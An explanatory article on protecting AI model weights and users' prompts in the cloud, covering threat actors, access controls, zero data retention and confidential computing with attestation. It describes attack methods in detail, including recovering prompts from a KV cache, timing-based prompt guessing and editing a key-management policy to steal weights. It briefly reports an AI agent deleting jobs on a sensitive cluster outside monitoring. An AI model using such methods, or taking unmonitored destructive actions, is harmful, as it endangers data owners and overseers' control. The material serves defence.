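# Keeping cloud-hosted AI models confidential: access controls or redesigned computation

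## What must be kept secret when a model runs in the cloud, and from whom?

Most organisations that use a large AI model send text over the internet to another company's data centre, where a copy of the model computes an answer and sends it back. The cloud is computing capacity that one company owns and many others rent. Confidentiality here means that nobody reads the text or copies the model without the owner's permission. This is hard to arrange because the people who want the secrecy and the people who control the machines usually work for different companies.

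Suppose a hospital sends its patients' notes to be summarized by a language model that an AI company trained and runs on servers rented from a cloud company. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security firm Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses the usual names for the three parties. The hospital is the data owner, and wants to hide the notes and summaries from both companies. The AI company is the model owner, and wants to keep everyone else, including the hospital, from obtaining the model. The cloud company is the service provider, and wants to be able to assure the other two that it cannot see the notes, the summaries or the model, presumably because this makes customers more willing to use its servers.

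Real arrangements can be more complicated. Some cloud companies run the model-serving software themselves and sell the model's answers instead of renting out bare machines. If the hospital trains the model further on its own records, it may own the adapted model. There is often a fourth party, the software firm that built the application the doctors type into. *Trust & Threat Model*, part of the chip maker NVIDIA's documentation, makes that firm responsible for handling prompts and for retention controls, but doesn't allow it to hold the model provider's keys or unencrypted weights.

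### The secrets

A model consists of weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, and an architecture, which is the order and layout of the calculations that use those numbers. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. RAND (2024), a US policy research organisation, judged the architecture harder to protect than the weights. It is a far smaller piece of information, many engineers need to know it, and one of them can leave with it memorised. The same is true of the techniques that make training work. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them, and securing a cloud server does little to prevent that.

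The hospital needs to keep both the prompt (the text it sends) and the answer secret. A summary of a patient's notes repeats the diagnosis, so it needs the same protection as the notes.

The working memory a model builds between prompt and answer is a less obvious secret. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on all the earlier ones. For every token $i$, each layer of the model multiplies its internal representation $x_i$ by two weight matrices to get a "key" and a "value", roughly $k_i = x_i W_k$ and $v_i = x_i W_v$. Later tokens use these keys and values, and recomputing them at every step would waste a lot of work, so the server stores them in this working memory, called the KV cache.

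*Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025) showed several ways to recover the user's text from the cache. If $W_v$ is square and invertible, an attacker can compute $x_i = v_i W_v^{-1}$, and in the first layer $x_i$ identifies the token directly. Many current models use matrices that can't be inverted, but the attacker can still guess the text one token at a time. They run candidate tokens through their own copy of the model, compare the resulting cache entries with the stolen one, and keep the token that matches before moving to the next position. Trying the most likely tokens first makes the search quick. A third method is to append an instruction such as "Repeat the previous content" to the stolen cache and let the model continue.

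The guessing attack needs the weights as well as the cache, so a stolen model helps a thief read the hospital's notes. In an ordinary deployment, the weights and the cache are on the same machines. The cache often takes up gigabytes, and operators almost always leave it unencrypted because encrypting it would slow the service too much. Luo and colleagues add that even services built to shield the computation may keep the cache outside the shield for speed. Newer designs that carry forward a running state instead of a growing cache are also vulnerable, according to *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026), although the observers in that study had only partial and noisy views of the state.

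The remaining secret is the training data, and how much its secrecy matters depends on where the data came from. AI companies scrape much of their training data from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, so, as RAND observed, they never had exclusive control of it. Secrecy matters more for the ten years of patient records that the hospital supplied for further training.

### Losing the weights and losing a prompt

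The most obvious difference between a model's weights and a user's data is size. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, and the programmer Willison (2026) put the download at 1.56 terabytes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. Moonshot published those weights, but their size gives an idea of how much data a thief would have to copy to steal a secret model. A page of clinical notes takes perhaps three kilobytes, about 500 million times less. Copying 1.56 terabytes over a one-gigabit connection takes around three and a half hours, and a defender who watches outgoing traffic has a fair chance of noticing that, but won't notice three kilobytes. Size protects the weights less than these figures suggest, though, because a thief can compress them before sending them.

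Nobody can undo a leak of a model's weights or a user's prompts. RAND wrote in 2024 that at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, had already leaked permanently, citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral. A thief who has the weights can run the model cheaply and without the owner's restrictions or monitoring. RAND cited a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, compared with an estimated half a cent or less to process a thousand tokens once someone has the weights. Stolen weights lose value as better models appear, whereas a diagnosis of HIV or schizophrenia in a leaked prompt stays sensitive for as long as the patient lives. But a single theft of the weights takes the entire model, while one leaked prompt exposes one patient.

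The two kinds of leak also harm different people. If weights leak, the AI company loses its investment, and the public may suffer too if the model has dangerous capabilities. A leaked prompt mainly harms the patient, who signed no contract with either company and has probably never heard of the cloud provider.

### Why the machine needs plaintext

*A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, distinguishes three states of data. Data at rest is in storage, data in transit is moving over a network, and data in use is in memory while a processor works on it. Encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it, works well for data at rest and in transit. Cloud operators usually encrypt data in both of those states and decrypt it for processing, according to *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock,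 Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST.

The server has to decrypt the data before it can run inference, which means running a trained model on new input. Inference consists mostly of multiplying the input by the weights, and multiplying two ordinarily encrypted numbers would produce noise. So the software fetches the keys, decrypts the notes and the weights, and places both in memory as plaintext (readable form). Homomorphic encryption permits computation on encrypted data, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in 2025 that it was not yet mature enough for AI inference at the scale and speed required.

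What matters, then, is who can read the memory. Three pieces of the machine come up constantly:

- The host operating system is the basic software that manages a physical computer's memory, files and programs.
- The hypervisor is the software that divides a physical computer into several virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer that a customer can rent.
- The GPU (graphics processing unit) is a chip, first built to draw video games, that does the bulk of a model's arithmetic and has memory of its own.

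The cloud company controls the hypervisor, which sits beneath the virtual machine where the AI company runs its model. Cohere's *Security Model*, an AI company's documentation for its encrypted inference product, says that without special protection the infrastructure provider therefore "can read anything in host memory". Cohere sells such protection, but its statement fairly describes how ordinary virtual machines work.

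### The attackers

An outside intruder begins with no legitimate access and gets in through a stolen password or a software flaw. The intruder then has whatever powers the compromised account or machine had, so a skilled enough intruder can do what one of the insiders described below can do. Even encrypted weights are useful to a thief, who can store them until the key leaks or someone breaks the cipher. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn of these "harvest now, decrypt later" attacks.

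Another tenant is a paying customer of the same cloud or model. Researchers at the University of Toronto built GPUBreach, an attack that corrupts a GPU's internal records of where it stores data. The attacker can then read and change anything in the GPU's memory, according to the university's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability*. A tenant who did this on a shared GPU could read other tenants' prompts.

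An attacker may also be able to learn a prompt without breaking in. Some services save computation by reusing one customer's KV cache when another customer sends the same text. *CachePrune* (2026) describes how an attacker can exploit this by sending a guess at someone else's prompt and checking whether the reply comes back unusually fast. Luo and colleagues doubt that this works well in practice, because common software reuses the cache only in blocks of 16 tokens. With about 100,000 possible tokens, a blind guess at one block has $100{,}000^{16}$, or $10^{80}$, possibilities. Hospitals should be less reassured by this figure, because their notes follow templates, and an attacker who knows the template may need to guess only a name and a drug.

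The company insider works for the AI company or one of its contractors. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* reports that US prosecutors charged a former OpenAI engineer over a recording device in an executive conference room. They allege the device was there to capture confidential talk about the company's technology. Insiders can also harm a data owner while following their employer's rules, because a patient's notes are no longer private once a stranger has read them, even if the stranger is a contractor doing an assigned job. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action in which two ChatGPT users allege that outside firms review millions of conversations without users' consent. In Law360's account, no court has ruled on these allegations.

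Cloud administrators work for the service provider and control the hypervisor, so in an unprotected system they can read the notes, the cache and the weights. They can also use management tools to duplicate or reconfigure a customer's machines.

Someone with physical access might be a repair technician or anyone who handles the hardware before it reaches the data centre. Memory chips keep their contents for a short while after the power goes off, and a "cold boot" attack reads them before they fade. More patient attackers can measure a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions, or open the chip and probe it. These attacks require skill and time next to the machine, and are a distant concern for most hospitals.

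The risk is higher for a model that a state wants. A state can recruit an insider, buy an unpublished software flaw and tamper with a delivery in the same operation. RAND grades protection for model weights from SL1, against amateur attackers, to SL5, against the most capable states.

For the data owner, a court order to disclose data can have the same effect as a break-in. In January 2026 a federal court in New York upheld orders that OpenAI hand over 20 million ChatGPT logs, with identifying details removed, in a copyright case. OpenAI keeps tens of billions of such logs, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). In March a magistrate judge ordered it to hand over another 88 million logs of the model's outputs, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports. On December 3 a California judge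 ordered the public release, with narrow exceptions, of a mass shooter's conversations with ChatGPT, which OpenAI had fought to keep sealed. The judge found that the company had failed to show that the US law against disclosing users' electronic communications applies to ChatGPT, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

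Our hospital would not have been in the 20-million sample. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) notes that the sample left out business customers and those who reach the model through OpenAI's programming interface. But that exclusion applied to one sample in one lawsuit, and a hospital would be unwise to treat it as a rule. It is more dependable that a company cannot hand over notes it never kept or cannot read.

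### Two approaches

One defense against these attackers is perimeter controls, which limit who and what can reach the service: identities, permissions, network limits, encryption of stored data, logs and contracts. They include "zero trust" systems, which check every request, even those from inside the company's own network. With all of these controls, the model still computes on plaintext.

The other way is to redesign training or inference, using hardware or cryptography, so that the operator of the machines cannot read the data or the model. The leading hardware approach is confidential computing, which runs the model inside a part of the machine whose memory the host cannot read.

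The two approaches differ in what the hospital has to take on trust. With perimeter controls, the hospital trusts the AI company and the cloud company to keep their promises and to keep intruders out. Redesigned computation aims to remove the need for those promises, though it may reduce speed or accuracy, and the hardware version requires the hospital to trust the chip makers instead. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box*, argue that existing methods fail to deliver privacy, model performance and efficiency together.

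An organisation can use both approaches, and probably should. Bartock and colleagues built a demonstration close to the hospital example, in which an encrypted model analyses sample health data. Their system gives the decryption key only to a machine that proves what hardware protections it has. The rule for releasing the key is a perimeter control that relies on proof from the redesigned machine. Other measures are still needed, because hardware protection doesn't cover everything. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) states that the technique guards against threats from outside the protected software but not against flaws within it. For example, encrypted memory will not stop a bug in the AI company's program from sending one hospital's summaries to another.

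Besides secrecy, a hospital needs integrity, which means that nobody has tampered with the model or its answers, and availability, which means that the service runs when doctors need it. A cloud company that can't read the notes still controls the machines, and Cohere concedes that the infrastructure operator can stop or restart even Cohere's encrypted service.

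## What do access controls around the service protect, and where do they stop?

To steal a model's weights, an intruder has to get into an account, reach the right network, obtain a decryption key, run some software and then copy out a very large file. Perimeter controls exist for each step. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes ASL-3, the protections the company adopted for models that might help people with a basic technical education make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They include more than 100 security controls against theft of the weights. Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in 2026, but it still commits to at least ASL-3 for such models whatever its competitors do, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI.

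### From the login to the weights

Most intruders start by taking over somebody's account. At Anthropic, a stolen password shouldn't be enough to do this, because staff also log in with a hardware key, a small device that signs the login cryptographically. The key signs only for the genuine site, so a fake login page can't collect a signature that would work on the real one. Permissions then limit what the account can do, ideally to what that person's job requires.

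This blocks ordinary phishing. It does much less against malware that waits on a laptop until its owner has logged in, so Anthropic also tries to limit what an attacker can do with each login. It requires a new login every hour for privileged cloud accounts, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary of a company document. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that the company has cut the number of accounts with standing access to weights or customer data. Some of those accounts belonged to programs, which can't press a hardware key.

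Network segmentation divides a company's network so that someone who breaks into the payroll system, for example, can't open a connection to the model servers. It can't block every connection to those servers, because an inference service has to accept requests from its customers. The extreme version is an air gap, which removes all connections to outside networks. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, and it planned to move some inference into isolated environments soon.

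Model weights should be encrypted in storage, usually with two keys. One encrypts the weights, and the other, which stays inside a key management service (KMS), encrypts the first key. Someone who only copies the files or steals a disk can't read the weights, but an intruder who also has permission to use the KMS can decrypt the first key and then the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an attacker who takes over the model owner's administrator account at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. The attacker finds the encrypted weights, looks up which key protects them and edits that key's policy to grant themselves access. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the KMS offline except when a server needs to load the weights.

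Requiring a second person's approval partly protects against a rogue or hijacked administrator. An Anthropic employee who needs the weights must authenticate with a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's authorization at that moment. The permission expires automatically. One stolen account or bribed employee is therefore not enough to get the weights, but two bribed employees would be. The larger gap is probably in the servers that answer customers. They have to load the weights whenever they start, and it would be impractical for a second person to approve every restart. An attacker who controls one of those servers can therefore get the weights without anyone's approval.

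To control a server or a laptop, an attacker usually has to run their own program. An allowlist prevents this by letting only approved software run. Anthropic uses one on its staff's devices and says that, together with detection software, it blocks "less sophisticated malware". A more skilled attacker can misuse an approved program, or insert malicious code into a program before it is approved. Anthropic guards against the second attack by requiring extra reviews for some changes to sensitive code, and cryptographic signatures on the changes themselves.

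### Getting a terabyte out

Most of these controls would look familiar at a bank. Limits on outgoing traffic are more particular to AI, because they exploit the size of the weights. If a model takes up $S$ bytes and the network lets out $r$ bits a second, copying it takes

$$t = \frac{8S}{r}$$

seconds. One terabyte is $8 \times 10^{12}$ bits, so at 100 megabits a second the copy takes 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours. At 1 megabit a second it takes about 93 days. The table also includes the 1.56-terabyte Kimi K3 and a three-kilobyte page of clinical notes.

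| Limit on outgoing traffic | 1 TB of weights | 1.56 TB of weights | 3 KB prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 3.5 hours | 0.00002 seconds |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 35 hours | 0.0002 seconds |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 144 days | 0.02 seconds |

If the theft takes 93 days, a security team has a good chance of noticing it, and the company may have released a better model by then. But a thief who can compress the weights to a quarter of their size needs only 23 days. If the limit applies to each machine separately, a thief with 100 machines needs only 22 hours, so the limit has to cover the total across all machines.

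A busy service also has to send a lot of legitimate data. If 10,000 people each receive 50 tokens a second, at about four bytes a token, their answers alone total 16 megabits a second, enough to carry a terabyte in under six days. The company therefore can't limit all its traffic to 1 megabit a second. It has to send the answers by a separate route and check that nothing else leaves by it.

Anthropic called its traffic limits "preliminary" in 2025 and published no rate. It expected to lower them until a thief would find it very difficult to remove the weights undetected, even after compromising much of the rest of the system. Its computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default, so someone has to open each permitted route deliberately. These controls don't stop a person from carrying a disk out of the building. In October 2026 Anthropic added the physical security of data centres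 to its goals, as it builds more of its own.

For the hospital, the last column of the table matters most. No workable limit would stop a prompt from getting out, because the service constantly sends messages of that size. Even a million three-kilobyte prompts would get through a limit of 1 megabit per second in less than seven hours.

### Logs and staff

A traffic limit only slows a theft, so someone has to detect it before it is complete. Anthropic collects its security logs centrally and runs automated alerts over them. Its 2024 plans for ASL-3 also included decoys such as fake model weights. Nobody has an honest reason to open a decoy, so an alert from one is much more informative than an alert about unusual traffic.

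Logs don't block anything, and they are useless for activity they don't cover. According to ai.rud.is, an AI agent deleted a large number of jobs on a sensitive Anthropic cluster. The company's automated monitoring covered neither the employee who started the work nor the agents involved, so Anthropic learned of the problem from the deletion itself. It believes the agent made a mistake but has no record to confirm this. Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development by January 2027.

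Staff remain a risk. The 2024 plans provided for clearance levels, which limit who may see what, and a programme that teaches employees to recognise and report insider threats. Vetting can uncover a false CV or an undisclosed tie to a competitor, but it can't predict who will take a bribe years later.

Anthropic states that ASL-3 covers "basic" insiders but not "sophisticated" ones. It defines sophisticated insiders by their access rather than their skill, as anyone who has standing access to systems that process the weights or who can request temporary access. The standard therefore excludes exactly the people that two-person approval is meant to check. Anthropic applies that control to them but doesn't claim that it is sufficient. Until May 2025, the month in which Anthropic activated ASL-3, the exclusion was narrower and applied only to "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

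States that target Anthropic specifically are also out of scope. According to ai.rud.is, the August 2026 report kept these limits and added that no frontier AI developer can currently stop such attackers. The report listed ten main controls and redacted the caveats on six of them, without identifying the six. There are good reasons not to publish weak points, but a customer can't tell from the list how well any single control works.

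### Zero trust

Zero-trust systems check every request for a resource, even those from inside the company's own network. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020) describes a design in which each request stops at an enforcement point while a policy engine checks the requester's identity, the device and its condition against the rules for that resource. If the request passes, a policy administrator tells the enforcement point to open a connection for that session. The same checks apply to requests between machines. Anthropic's internal services, for example, now have to verify each other's identity before they communicate, so an intruder who has captured one service can't simply call the others.

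When the hospital's application sends a request through such a system, it presents its credentials, the engine approves them and the enforcement point opens a connection to the model server. The server then decrypts the patient's notes and computes on them as plaintext, as it would without zero trust. Every decision in the architecture is about whether to allow a connection, so none changes what is in the server's memory or who can read it through lower-level software such as the operating system. NIST calls the area behind the enforcement point an "implicit trust zone" and advises making it as small as possible. A careful operator can shrink it to a single server, but the zone still includes that server's operating system.

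### Keeping the cloud company's staff out

Most of the AI company's controls do not restrict the cloud company's administrators, who work on the layer beneath. Some cloud companies have therefore tried to remove their own staff's access. The best-known example is the AWS Nitro System, the hardware and software that runs Amazon's virtual machines. AWS says its employees cannot log in to Nitro machines and do maintenance through a fixed set of logged commands, none of which can read a customer's memory.

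Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that AWS also puts this guarantee in its service terms. They warn that outsiders usually find such a design difficult to verify, but say that a third party did so for Nitro. That third party, the security firm NCC Group, reviewed the design in 2023 and found no gap that would undermine AWS's claims. This is better evidence than most cloud customers get. A design review shows that a system built to the plan would keep staff out, but the customer still has to trust that AWS built it that way and hasn't changed it since.

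To exclude its staff thoroughly, a cloud company also has to restrict their use of the management tools, which can copy a customer's machines or change those machines' security settings.

### Zero data retention

Traffic limits can't protect prompts, so the main perimeter control for prompts is deleting them. Under zero data retention (ZDR), the AI company agrees not to keep a customer's prompts and answers once it has served the request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) calls this "a clear promise", and the promise is a contract term. If the company honors it, there is no stored data for an intruder to steal or a court to demand later. ZDR doesn't stop someone from reading the server's memory while the model is working.

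Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists exceptions to the promise. Anthropic may keep data when the law requires it, and if its automated safety systems flag a conversation, it may keep that conversation for up to two years. Some features also cannot work without storing data. Anthropic keeps batch jobs for 29 days, and uploaded files until they expire or the customer deletes them. When a customer with ZDR uses these features, ZDR does not cover the stored data, and usually no error message warns the customer. Prompt caching counts as compatible with ZDR, although the server keeps the KV cache in memory for a set period after sending the answer.

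A bigger exception began in June 2026, when Anthropic started keeping prompts and answers for 30 days on its most capable models, including for many customers who had ZDR. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as sending hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt until one works. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and each access goes into a log the reviewers can't alter.

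Many companies in regulated industries found this difficult to accept. OpenAI responded in August by previewing a system that looks for misuse across interactions while keeping ZDR. The system would send OpenAI only a narrowly defined safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic's alternative, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, lets customers store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys and audit logs. Anthropic's automated systems still analyse the traffic, but they send any warnings to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee has to review the traffic.

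A customer can check only part of this. They can read the contract, see the retention period on their account's settings page, and compare the features they use with Anthropic's published table. If they store the data themselves, they can also see their own access logs. They can't see whether a copy of a prompt remains on the provider's servers. The settings page displays what the provider has configured, so a forgotten debugging log wouldn't appear there.

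Anthropic doesn't recommend ZDR for our hospital. It offers customers covered by HIPAA, the US health privacy law, a separate arrangement that allows some storage but requires encryption, access controls and audit logs. This arrangement is safer for a doctor who picks the wrong feature by accident, because the system rejects most requests that use a feature outside the agreement, whereas under ZDR they usually go through.

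### Privilege on the host

None of these controls stops someone who has gained enough privilege on the host from reading the plaintext in its memory. Adding more software doesn't solve this because, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out, if one module in the operating system's kernel isolates a program, another can disable or bypass that isolation.

Defenders reply that this privilege is very hard to gain, and that a company doesn't need any perfect control if it has enough decent ones. An attacker has to get past the hardware key, the network rules, the second approver and the allowlist, and sets off alarms along the way. If there were five layers and each stopped nine in ten of the attackers who reached it, only one attacker in 100,000 would get through.

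The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently, and often they don't. The administrator who edited the key policy in the earlier example might also be able to change network rules and switch off logging, so one stolen account would defeat three layers at once. Much of Anthropic's recent work, such as cutting standing access, is meant to ensure that no such account exists. The defenders' reply is persuasive when the attackers are criminals or ordinary corporate spies. It is weak when the attacker is a state, as Anthropic concedes in its own exclusions. It is also weak when the attacker is a cloud administrator who has these privileges from the start, unless the cloud company has removed them.

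Layered access controls also protect the weights better than the prompts, because a thief must keep privileged access for a long time to steal the weights. An intruder sending out data at 1 megabit a second could take 2,500 pages of patients' notes in one minute, but less than a thousandth of one percent of a one-terabyte model.

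## How does confidential computing change the path of a request?

Confidential computing is meant to keep even a privileged host from reading patients' notes. The model runs inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), which can be a whole virtual machine or part of a processor. The processor encrypts the TEE's memory with a key that it generates and never reveals to software. According to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*, an administrator who copies the memory or a thief who tries a cold-boot attack gets nothing useful, and the processor destroys the key when the TEE shuts down.

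The hospital can't see any of this from its end of the connection. A dishonest operator could run an ordinary server and call it a TEE, or run a genuine TEE containing a program that copies every note. Most of the extra steps in a request's path therefore prove what software a machine is running before anyone sends it a secret.

### Building and starting the server

Long before the hospital sends anything, someone writes the program that will run inside the TEE. In the design by Pattern Labs (now called Irregular) and Anthropic, this program is a loader. It fetches the encrypted weights and prompts, decrypts them, runs the model and encrypts the answers. The loader contains no secrets, because its files are unencrypted and anyone who obtained them could examine them. The same loader can therefore serve many models, and the hospital, the AI company and the cloud company can all inspect it,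 which matters because it can read everything they want to hide from each other.

The developer then computes the program's measurement and publishes it. A measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from a file. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different string. To match a measurement to readable source code, someone has to rebuild exactly the same program, which is difficult.

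When the machine starts, the hardware takes measurements of its own. It hashes each piece of software before running it, beginning with the firmware and moving on to the operating system and the loader. It folds each result into a register $r$:

$$r_{\text{new}} = H(r_{\text{old}} \,\|\, H(\text{component}))$$

Here $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ joins two strings. Software can add to the register but can't set it to a value of its choice, so a malicious component can't erase its own trace once the hardware has measured it. The final value depends on every component and their order.

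These measurements cover only what the machine loaded at startup, so they wouldn't include a program added later. Cohere deals with this by making the system's main files read-only and adding a policy that restricts what can run inside the virtual machine after startup.

### Releasing the weights

The machine can now fetch the encrypted weights from storage, but it has no key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how it gets one:

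1. The TEE generates a one-time pair of keys, a public key $p$ and a private key $s$ that stays inside.
2. The hardware signs an attestation, $A = \text{Sign}(m, p)$, which contains the measurement $m$ and the public key. The TEE sends it to the KMS, along with the weights key in encrypted form.
3. The KMS checks that the signature comes from genuine hardware and that $m$ is on its list of approved measurements.
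4. The KMS decrypts the weights key, encrypts it again to $p$ and sends it back.
5. The TEE uses $s$ to recover the weights key and decrypts the weights in its own memory.

The TEE has no network connection except a tunnel through programs on the host, so the host carries all of these messages. The host can delay or drop them, but it can't read the weights key without $s$, and it can't substitute its own public key because $p$ is part of what the hardware signed.

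The KMS also has to keep its list of approved measurements up to date. If the AI company fixes a serious bug in the loader but leaves the old version's measurement on the list, an attacker who controls the host can start the old version, which produces a genuine attestation, and then use the bug to take the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "bring your own vulnerable enclave" ("enclave" is another word for a TEE). The KMS must also refuse any TEE running in debug mode, since the host can look inside it.

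The assurance that the hardware is genuine comes from its manufacturer. On Intel and AMD processors, the attestation's signature traces back to the chip maker. Amazon builds the hardware for its own version, Nitro Enclaves, and signs the attestations itself, so a hospital using it has to trust Amazon as the manufacturer even if it doesn't trust Amazon as the operator.

### Sending the prompt

The hospital's software now makes a similar check. It requests an attestation, ideally with a fresh random number so that the operator can't replay an old attestation. In Cohere's service, Intel Trust Authority, a separate Intel service, examines the evidence. The hospital's software checks Intel's result and doesn't connect if the TEE isn't genuine or runs unexpected code. Otherwise, it encrypts the notes with a public key whose matching private key exists only inside the TEE.

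An ordinary secure web connection usually ends at a front server, which decrypts the request, checks the customer's account and passes the text to the model server. If the front server is outside a TEE, anyone with enough privilege on it can read the request, however well the operator protects the model server. By contrast, Cohere's load balancer, which distributes requests among machines, handles only encrypted text.

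Inside the TEE, the loader decrypts the notes, the model computes a summary and the loader encrypts the summary for the hospital. The hospital and the loader have to use the encrypted request to agree on the key for the summary. If that key were sent unencrypted alongside the request, a company relaying the traffic could replace it with its own and read the summary.

The hospital now knows which program processed its notes and that the host couldn't see them during processing. It doesn't know whether the program handles the notes safely, because a program with a bug can still have a valid attestation. NVIDIA lists vulnerable inference code and applications that log what users send among the threats its design doesn't protect against.

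### Extending the protection to the GPU

Protecting only the main processor would leave the notes and weights exposed as soon as they moved to the memory of an unprotected GPU.

Some accelerators (GPUs and similar chips) can themselves act as TEEs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give NVIDIA's H100 as an example. When the protected virtual machine starts, it checks the GPU's attestation and sets up an encrypted session with it. Cohere's service does this with SPDM, a standard protocol that hardware devices use to authenticate each other and agree on keys. To send the notes, the virtual machine encrypts them and places them in a staging area in ordinary memory, where the host can see only ciphertext. The GPU copies the ciphertext and decrypts it in its private memory.

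The session also protects the commands that tell the GPU what to run. Otherwise, the host could alter them to make the GPU copy the decrypted weights back out. The GPU also disables its debugging tools and performance counters because they would reveal something about the computation.

This arrangement uses two TEEs, because the main processor decrypts the data and encrypts it again for the GPU. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a version with only one TEE, in which the GPU obtains the key directly and the main processor forwards ciphertext it can't read. An attacker could then control the operating system and everything else on the main processor without being able to read the notes.

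A large model needs more than one GPU. Kimi K3, at 1.56 terabytes, wouldn't fit on five GPUs with 288 gigabytes each, even without the KV cache. The GPUs constantly exchange intermediate results, and an attacker may be able to work out the text from these, so the links between the GPUs need protection too. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave these links out of their paper. NVIDIA's H100 generation restricts which devices can use the links but doesn't encrypt them, while its successor, Blackwell, can.

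When a model runs across several servers, each server must also verify that the others are genuine. In Google's Private AI Compute, a service that processes personal data with the company's larger models, the servers attest to one another and encrypt the traffic between them.

Other accelerators have no confidential-computing features, so a designer can only attach them to a protected virtual machine. The main processor or the hypervisor can block everything outside the TEE from reaching the chip. Or the designer can treat the entire virtual machine as the TEE, which is simpler but adds a full operating system to the software everyone has to trust. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this approach "not airtight". Either way of attaching the chip leaves the data unencrypted on its way there, so someone with a probe on the connection could read it. If the hypervisor enforces the separation, whoever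 controls the hypervisor could remove it.

### Protecting the notes, the weights or both

The KMS check protects the weights, and the check by the hospital's software protects the notes. A system can have one without the other. An AI company could run its model in a TEE to hide the weights from the cloud company while its own front server decrypts every prompt. The AI company could truthfully advertise that this service uses confidential computing, but the hospital's notes would be no safer than before. A service running a model that anyone can download has no weights to hide, but it can still use a TEE to protect prompts.

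NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its design for running secret models on customers' machines compares three arrangements. An ordinary cloud service protects the model but requires customers to send their data to the model's owner. A freely downloadable model run on the customer's machines protects the data but not the weights, which anyone can download. NVIDIA argues that running a secret model in a TEE on the customer's machines protects both.

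To protect both, the hospital and the AI company need to agree on the program that handles them. The AI company usually writes this program. If it also builds the program in private, the hospital can learn from the attestation only that a program the company approved is running. But the company is one of the parties the hospital wants to exclude, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic want all parties to be able to audit the source code.

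NVIDIA asks for less, expecting the parties to agree on signed software, permitted network routes, logging rules and the conditions for releasing keys. It suggests source review mainly for high-assurance deployments, such as those where code handles customers' data. This makes sense for a hospital that runs the model in its own building, because it controls the network and can block all outgoing traffic except the answers. It is less reassuring in somebody else's cloud, where the hospital would have to trust another company to block that traffic.

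### Who holds the key to the weights?

Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three places for the KMS that holds the weights key. The easiest is the cloud company's own KMS, which may already be able to check attestations from the company's TEEs.

Suppose the AI company uses the one at AWS, with a rule that allows decryption only for a TEE with measurement $m$. Nobody can use the key from a laptop, including the company's own engineers. Then an attacker steals the company's AWS administrator account, as in the earlier example of the edited key policy. The attestation requirement doesn't stop them, because it is only a line in a policy that the account can edit:

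- **Before the edit:** allow decryption if the measurement is $m$.
- **After the edit:** allow decryption if the measurement is $m$, or if the request comes from the attacker's account.

The attacker downloads the encrypted weights, has the KMS decrypt the weights key, and uses that key to decrypt the weights on their own computer, without needing access to the TEE. The original rule is still in place, so the service keeps running normally and customers notice nothing.

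Permission to edit the policy therefore amounts to permission to decrypt the weights. The AI company can require a second person to approve every edit and can set an alarm for changes, but these are perimeter controls again. Better account security also can't stop the cloud company, which runs this KMS, from bypassing the policy and using the key itself. That would defeat the AI company's purpose in putting its model in a TEE, which was to keep the cloud company out.

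The AI company could instead run its own KMS on a machine it controls, perhaps in another company's cloud. An attacker with the AWS account could then no longer edit the policy. But the company would have to protect the connection between the KMS and the TEE, store the keys safely and write software that checks attestations correctly. All three are difficult, and a mistake in the attestation check could release the weights to a fake TEE. Someone could also steal the accounts of the new KMS's administrators. A small AI company may well be safer using the cloud company's KMS with strict approval for policy edits than using a KMS it built badly.

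The most secure place to keep the key is inside the TEE. The key is created there and never leaves, and the rule for using it can be part of the measured software, so an administrator can't change the rule without changing the measurement. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's two highest security levels effectively require this option.

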